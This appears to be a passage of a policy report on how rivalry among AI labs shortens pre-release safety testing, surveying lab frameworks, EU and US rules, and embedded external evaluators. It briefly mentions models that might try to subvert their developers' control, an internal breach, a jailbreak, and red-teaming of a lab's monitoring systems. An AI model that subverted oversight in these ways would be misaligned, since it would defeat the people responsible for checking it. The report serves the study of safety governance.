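In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player's company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. At the end, the company in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of this rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum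 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The results did not support the main predictions that Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The scoring may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, one unsafe choice is enough to beat someone who always plays safe, and it carries only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group.

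The findings about rivalry came from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned. The clearest finding was that players tended to copy each other. A player who had just made a safe choice had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe one next if the opponent had made an unsafe choice. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference could be due to chance.

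The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

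Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests that offer some indirect support. In those experiments, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got most of the reward, though the effect depended on the details of the contest.

Players in the game also saw their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, information that AI labs lack. A lab can copy a rival's launch date more easily than its level of caution, which outsiders seldom see. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an unsafe AI model could also harm the public. Each participant decided alone, whereas labs have safety staff, boards and lawyers who may object to a risky decision.

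### Films that open on the same weekend

Studies of film releases help explain why launches bunch together, but not whether rushing is dangerous. Einav (2002) explains in *Seasonality and Competition in Time* that the release date is one of a film distributor's main strategic choices because demand is seasonal, films have short runs in cinemas, and distributors do not compete on price. AI models are also the newest product for only a short time, but labs do compete on price.

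Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated that US films are released too close together around big holiday weekends, and that total box office revenue would rise if distributors moved some of these releases by a week or two. He based this on a mathematical model of distributors' choices, not on observations of what happened when they changed dates.

Distributors can therefore choose the same weekend because they all want its large audience, even if none is trying to spoil another's opening. This could explain some clusters of AI launches, such as the one just before the 2026 Super Bowl. If Einav's result applied to AI, a lab that expected to share a launch day could gain publicity by waiting a week, which would also give its testers more time.

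But film distributors often try to avoid their closest rivals. *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) found that distributors are more likely to reschedule a film when its original date is crowded with films that share its genre, director or actors. OpenAI reportedly did the opposite when it chose to launch the day before Google's conference. A distributor may lose ticket sales to a similar film on the same weekend. A lab that launches close to a rival's event can take some of the rival's news coverage, and it may value that even if waiting would bring more coverage of its own.

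## What the labs have promised about testing before release

The leading labs have repeatedly promised to test their models before release. But neither their own safety frameworks nor the commitments they made to governments in 2023 and 2024 set a minimum testing period, so a lab can keep its promise whether it tests for three days or six months. Some frameworks also let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. The newest proposals, from late 2026, would limit how capable models become but would have little effect on when labs launch them.

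### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, contains the most ambitious promise about rivalry. It covers the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

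The clause sets no length of testing and doesn't cover ordinary launches. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. A few months earlier, OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT, partly because of a rumour about Anthropic. That didn't break the promise, since Anthropic was nowhere near AGI, but it shows how little the clause restrained everyday competition.

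*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the clause. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the clause because it is a prediction and names no condition that would require OpenAI to act. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may be right, but OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, in June 2026. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the clause's conditions.

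### Commitments to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, partly using independent experts, and to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the best then available. They did not specify how long testing should last or when the reports were due.

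OpenAI could therefore cite these commitments to defend GPT-4o, even though the final tests took about a week. The promise to publish reports was just as flexible. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the model's release, and Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card about three weeks after release.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model. They agreed to define what level of risk was intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and finished its framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4. That month, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google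 DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments with its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was keeping them.

The promise that comes closest to addressing testing time is one OpenAI made separately on the day of the Seoul commitments. It promised to add time for safety testing before major launches but didn't specify how much. Eleven months later, according to the Financial Times, some testers had less than a week to test o3.

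Six companies signed another voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits and board oversight might make it harder for executives to overrule testers, but they don't by themselves give testers more time for testing.

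### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
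- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI has made no such acknowledgement, so it has apparently never used the clause. The clause would be a poor way to respond to a surprise launch, because OpenAI would need time to find out how dangerous the rival's model was and how well the rival had protected it. A lab in a hurry could also shorten its tests without the clause, because the framework never set their length.

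The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser and has no list of conditions like OpenAI's. Google treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good if only one company adopts them, and says that whether it adopts them itself may depend on what other developers do.

Anthropic has had a similar clause since 2024, when its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed lower safeguards if a rival was about to create a serious risk without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. But its main promise, to pause, remained in the policy until 2026.

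### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

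Anthropic also changed the policy's testing schedule under time pressure. The policy originally required it to evaluate its models every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), it finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do).

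In May 2025, Anthropic made a change that is harder to defend. It narrowed the third level's protections against theft so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, so the change hardly affected the risk. Even if that was right, a company that can loosen a rule days before first applying it could also loosen a rule about testing time.

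In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

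Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
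| All rivals at a similar level have strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some rivals are careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is inferred from the other three and describes when a lab is most tempted to hurry. It also matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes few precautions when the second team is close behind.

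Anthropic added a requirement that it publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already create, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic also has to describe how its protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. But it doesn't publish these reports with each new model, so most launches depend on the system card. It must send some reports to outside reviewers and ask for comments within 30 days, but it doesn't have to delay a launch until they reply.

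Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. This objection is serious because Anthropic's strategy relies on other companies following its example.

Anthropic has still slowed down voluntarily. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and in November it announced the six-week delay to its next model. But the change made this restraint harder for rivals to predict. Anthropic (2026) lists four updates to the policy between February and July, so a competitor would be unwise to plan around any one version.

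### The case for and against such clauses

The best argument for these clauses is that a lab holding back alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. The public would then face the danger anyway, and the careful lab would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. A conditional promise may also be more honest than one the company is certain to abandon under pressure, which is misleading.

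This argument applies more strongly to a long pause than to a few weeks of testing. A lab that takes two extra weeks before a launch loses some press coverage and sales, but rarely its place in the industry. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and released a replacement within about seven weeks.

The main objection is that if every lab has such a clause, each can use another's release to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two labs are at 8 when a third releases a dangerous model at 3. Under OpenAI's conditions, the first two could drop to just above 3. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival therefore keeps safeguards from falling to zero, but one careless company can still lead the rest to weaken theirs. A lab without that requirement could go even lower.

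The condition about overall risk can also fail, less obviously, when several labs each add a small risk. Suppose the careless lab's model creates a 10% chance of disaster, and four other labs relax their safeguards so that each of their models independently adds a 2% chance. Each of the four can truthfully say that it raises the total by less than two percentage points, which may not sound meaningful, but together they raise it from 10% to 17%.

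A lab also interprets its own clauses, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much can depend on that interpretation. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a rival's safeguards were weaker. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly is valuable because it would at least give critics something to examine.

### Limits on capability

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to all labs. Jakub Pachocki made the first version of the proposal, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what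 models do. According to Constantin, the two men did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 1-in-8 chance would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

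Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for labs to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that loss does not measure.

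In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. He found that, among freely downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading labs, which he considers far from certain, progress that now takes six months would take about a year under the limit.

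The measure has supporters too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR who preferred it to a limit on computing power, since labs keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores showed competitors where OpenAI stood. The race models suggest that such knowledge can either calm rivals or make a close race more dangerous.

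None of this would affect launch timing much. Two labs with models below the limit could still race to launch first. A lab determines most of its model's perplexity early in training, whereas OpenAI made its hurried decisions about GPT-4o and o3 at the end. In the same post, OpenAI also lists benefits of commercial competition, including progress and choice for customers.

Limits might still help if a lab had to demonstrate its safeguards before passing a threshold, because the demonstration would take time and a rival at the same threshold would have to wait as well. But this would protect only the few models that crossed a threshold. Launches could also bunch up, because several labs might have models waiting when the industry agreed to raise the limit.

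### Norms about timing

A lab could protect testing time more directly by refusing to set a launch date until its safety staff had approved the model. OpenAI described something close to this rule when it told Fortune that only safety and readiness determine its dates, but it had invited staff to GPT-4o's launch party before the final tests began. No major lab has publicly adopted the rule, which would be inconvenient because a company has to reserve computing power and prepare its customers. A more practical rule would let a lab plan a date but require it to postpone if the tests were unfinished or had gone badly. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest example.

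Publishing the system card on release day is a more common practice. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, and it lets outsiders look for gaps while the launch is still news. But a card published on time can still describe hurried work, and writing it takes up some of the testers' time in the last few days before release. A lab could reduce this problem by publishing on release day what it knew when it approved the model and listing unfinished tests with a date for each.

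Publishing testing times would fill the biggest gap in the evidence. METR published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI reported in its GPT-6 Astra system card that Apollo had three days. A useful standard would include the date each tester received the final version, the number of people working on it and the date of the decision to release. Readers could then compare testing times with the EU's figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

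In the example with two labs, a lab that launches early gains 4 units of attention and loses *c* units. If *c* is 3, the lab gains 1 unit overall by hurrying. But if publishing a short testing time lost it more than 1 further unit in trust or customers, it would do better to wait. It is uncertain whether the public would react that strongly. Amodei argues that safety practices spread partly because new recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible. It can't work for testing times that nobody publishes.

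Labs have most often protected time for testing by announcing a model before releasing it, as Google did with Gemini Ultra and OpenAI did with o3. This works best if the company gives only a rough release date. Outsiders can't check the company's claims until the release, but it could offset this by giving independent testers access on the day of the announcement.

Disclosure norms also depend on companies reporting their own bad news promptly. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models the day before, and did not tell the public until the 26th.

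### What competition law allows

Each lab can adopt any of these norms alone, but it would worry less about losing ground if its rivals did too. An agreement to do so raises legal questions, because US and European law forbid agreements between competitors that unduly restrict competition.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected any defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Labs would face the same difficulty if they agreed to launch less often on the grounds that rivalry makes them careless, even if their intentions were good.

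An agreement on minimum standards is easier to justify than one that limits how well companies may perform. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A minimum testing period, by contrast, would leave any lab free to test for longer. Labs can probably also share test methods and warnings about dangers. Exchanging confidential launch dates, or agreeing that nobody will release a model in December, would be much riskier.

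No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI labs, so these points are inferences from other industries. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something labs could adopt "individually", which is legally safer than a contract, although companies that coordinate through public statements can still attract suspicion. The Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it might need its own legal clearance. In the United States, competitors may jointly ask the government to impose a common minimum standard, which is a safer option for labs that want one.

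## Laws and outside testers that could protect testing time

No major law in force in December 2026 guarantees testers a set number of days with a finished model. The European Union comes closest, as its code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. State laws in the US mainly require labs to publish their rules and results, and federal testing before release is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside testers work inside the company, which could help more than a longer wait before launch if the testers see new models early enough.

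| Arrangement | Time for testing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate" time, with at least 20 business days as an example | Report to regulators, normally by release |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the lab's own framework promises | Framework, and a report by release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only what the lab's own framework promises | Framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
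| Illinois's SB 315 | Only what the lab's own framework promises | Independent audits from 2028 |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | No duty | No duty |
| Testers inside the labs | Access during development, but no minimum before a launch | Public reports, with redactions |

### The EU's 20 business days

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The article doesn't specify how long an evaluation should last.

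The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led its drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET explains that regulators will presume a lab that follows the Code is complying with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

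Signatories to the Code promise their evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is weaker than the requirement that Charnock and colleagues describe in one passage, so a lab could give its testers less time and argue that it was adequate for the model in question.

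The Code also doesn't say which version of the model the 20 days start from, so a lab could count days that testers spent on an early checkpoint. A separate rule limits this by requiring the lab to complete a full risk assessment before release and to reuse earlier results only where they are still appropriate. The lab could not reuse results from a checkpoint that behaved differently from the final model.

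Labs must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate time, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the lab has already assessed. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The lab looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

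The first exception suits small updates. The older model must normally have had a full assessment itself, which should make it harder for a lab to exempt a long series of upgrades by comparing each one only with the one before it.

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a full safety report by the time it releases the model. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the lab is acting in good faith and the lab supplies an interim version explaining why it judged the risks acceptable. A hurried lab can therefore delay finishing the report by about three weeks, but it must still judge the risks before release. The full report must describe the resources that evaluators received, including time, so the AI Office should be able to learn how long testing lasted even when the public can't. The Code requires labs to publish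 only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Two other rules relate to problems in earlier launches. A lab must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, though it is unclear whether this covers later amendments, like the one Anthropic made eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. After release, labs must give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. Testers whose requests Claude Fable 5 refused could have used such a version.

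Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But a lab doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. To punish a lab for testing too briefly, the Commission would have to show that the time was inadequate for that particular model, which is much harder than checking whether testing lasted a set number of days.

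### State laws and the wording of frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part, but the lab doesn't have to disclose how long anyone tested. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published the model card three weeks later, it would probably be breaking the law's deadline.

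New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Fast incident reports help officials respond after something goes wrong, but they don't give testers more time.

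A duty to follow one's own framework protects testing time only if the framework promises some. Compare two invented promises:

- "We evaluate our models thoroughly before release."
- "External evaluators receive the final version at least 20 business days before release."

A lab that gave evaluators three days could plausibly say it had kept the first promise, but it would clearly have broken the second. No leading lab's framework contains anything like the second.

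These laws may discourage precise promises. A lab that promised 20 days of testing and gave 15 would be breaking the law, but it could legally give three if it had promised nothing, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the number out. Labs can also rewrite their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish and justify a material change. A lab could therefore shorten a promised testing period just before a launch and explain why afterwards.

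Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier labs' safety practices. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditors verify that a lab is keeping its own commitments, so the state doesn't have to rely on the lab's reports about itself. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

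An auditor who can read internal schedules might be able to tell whether a launch date moved and which tests were unfinished. That evidence is missing for most launches since ChatGPT. But a lab could still easily pass an audit against a vague framework. A lab may also release several models between audits, so the auditor would often discover a hurried test only after millions of people had used the model.

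### Federal testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's summary, the order requires officials to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for their developers. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to models before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early access.

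This testing therefore legally depends on the company's consent. An executive order directs federal officials but doesn't by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model. The limits on GPT-5.6 later that month also came from a request. A lab can agree to early access but give the government only a few days, and the public may not find out because the process for choosing models is classified.

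The government also has compulsory powers, but they are poorly suited to protecting testing time. It suspended Fable 5 on national security grounds through an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic said it had to switch the model off for everyone to be sure of complying. It also disputed the reason for the directive, saying the reported jailbreak involved minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Such an order can stop people from using a model, but it sets no standard for testing. The threat of another one might still persuade labs to offer officials early access.

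The White House accord of September 2026 goes a little further on outside testing. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on that pledge.

### Testers inside the labs

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading lab give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

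Continuous access can replace much of a long testing window because a lot of testers' work doesn't require the final model. They can learn the lab's systems, build tests, fix the ones that don't work and study early checkpoints while training continues. When the final version arrives, they mainly have to check what has changed.

In the earlier example, a hidden flaw takes 60 days to find on average, so testers who see only the final model, for seven days, have an 11% chance of finding it. If they have already spent 60 days testing checkpoints that contain the flaw, the chance rises to 67%. But if the flaw first appears in the last stage of training, the chance is still 11%. Embedded testers therefore still need some time with the final version, particularly if the lab changes the model late.

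Deeper access to a model can also save testers time. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one reply out of 10,000. Testers who can only send prompts and read replies would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can estimate some behaviours directly, without waiting for them to appear.

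Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some risks, no matter how long the testing lasts. A model can do damage inside the lab months before its release, as happened with the Hugging Face breach. The danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo would gain work if labs hired embedded evaluators, but the breach is good evidence for its argument.

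OpenAI's version is narrower than Anthropic's. On 12 September, soon after Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman promised "employee level" access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
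| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but reached the same conclusion, and thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Transluce, one of the four organisations in the pilot, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable"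 to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

None of the published terms lets a tester delay a launch. The pilots also have end dates, so they don't yet provide continuous access. Transluce's ends in mid-January, and a model that OpenAI completes in February would be covered only if the two agree on the larger assessment they intend to begin in early 2027. The pilots focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, so OpenAI could follow all four agreements and still rush its tests of whether a new model helps people build weapons.

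### Redaction and independence

The labs have some control over what their testers publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

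Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so people other than OpenAI's executives will see it. But the public might learn about a problem only after OpenAI has released the model, when it is too late to call for a delay.

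METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, although METR was allowed to say so and to list what was missing.

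Critics question that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges thinks many of METR's people would have to step aside under the standards of a financial audit.

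Gyges is right about authority, since the arrangement exists only because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR does reach its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A friendly tester with good access can evidently find things the company has missed. It is less clear whether such a tester would publicly oppose a launch and risk losing that access.

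### What more time would cost

A longer testing window delays a model's benefits. If every release moved back four weeks, users would always be four weeks behind, but new models would keep arriving at the same rate. For most people that is a modest loss. The loss is larger when a model can fix urgent problems, but gradual release can reduce it. For example, while the public still had no access to a Mythos-class model, Anthropic expanded its programme for finding software flaws with Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

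A rule that covers only some labs also gives the others an advantage. In the example with two labs, both get 6 units of attention if a rule makes both wait. If the rule covers only one, its rival can launch early and get 10 units less the penalty *c*, while the lab that waited gets 2. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells its model there, wherever it is based, but a lab could still launch in the US first and get most of the press coverage. A revenue threshold like New York's exempts smaller developers, who might be tempted to launch sooner to get noticed.

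There are also few qualified testers. If five labs each released seven major models a year and outsiders tested each one for 20 business days, every type of risk would require 700 days of work, or nearly three full-time teams at 250 days a year. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Covering them all would take about 11 teams, before allowing for training or for launches in the same week. Testers already familiar with a lab's systems could work faster, but embedding them ties them to one company for months. Testers who move between labs may also carry secrets, which is one reason the labs insist on redactions.

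A fixed minimum for testing time could also become the usual amount. If the minimum were four weeks, a lab that would have given testers six might give only four and cite the rule in its defence. If the minimum counted days but not people or computing power, a lab could assign two testers for 20 days where it would once have assigned ten for a week.

### A minimum, a veto or a fine

Governments could protect testing in three main ways: setting a minimum testing period, requiring independent approval of each release, or punishing labs afterwards for inadequate testing. These measures would have worked differently for GPT-4o and Bard, because OpenAI was short of time, whereas Google had a finished review that its leaders did not accept.

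| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Bard, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 20 business days with the final model | Release in early June, about three weeks after Google's conference | Little change, since the reviewers had finished |
| Independent approval | Delay if the approver insisted on finished and verified tests | Delay if the approver agreed with the reviewers |
| Penalties afterwards | Depends on the likely fine and the chance of discovery | Depends on whether the law set a standard that Bard failed |

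A minimum testing period deals most directly with competition for attention. With one in place, OpenAI would have gained nothing by pressing GPT-4o's testers to finish in a week. The rule is easy to check, and a lab knows that its rivals have to wait too. It is harder to decide which changes to the model should restart the clock. Labs can hand over an unfinished model if no change does, but if every change does, a lab that finds a flaw on day 18 has a reason to leave it unfixed. A sensible rule would restart the clock for changes that make the model more capable and require only a short retest after safety fixes.

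Independent approval is the only one of the three that would stop a lab from ignoring a bad result, but the approver needs a standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An approver would often have to rely on personal judgement, and could block harmless models or give way to a confident lab. The drug studies also suggest that the power to refuse may not be enough, since officials who had it still approved worse drugs just before their deadlines.

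A narrower approval would avoid part of this difficulty. The approver would certify only that evaluators had received the final version of the model, completed their planned tests and had time to check the results, not that the model was safe. Someone inside the company could do this if they weren't also responsible for the product's success. The Code already encourages labs to give responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. An embedded tester would be more independent and would already know which tests were unfinished.

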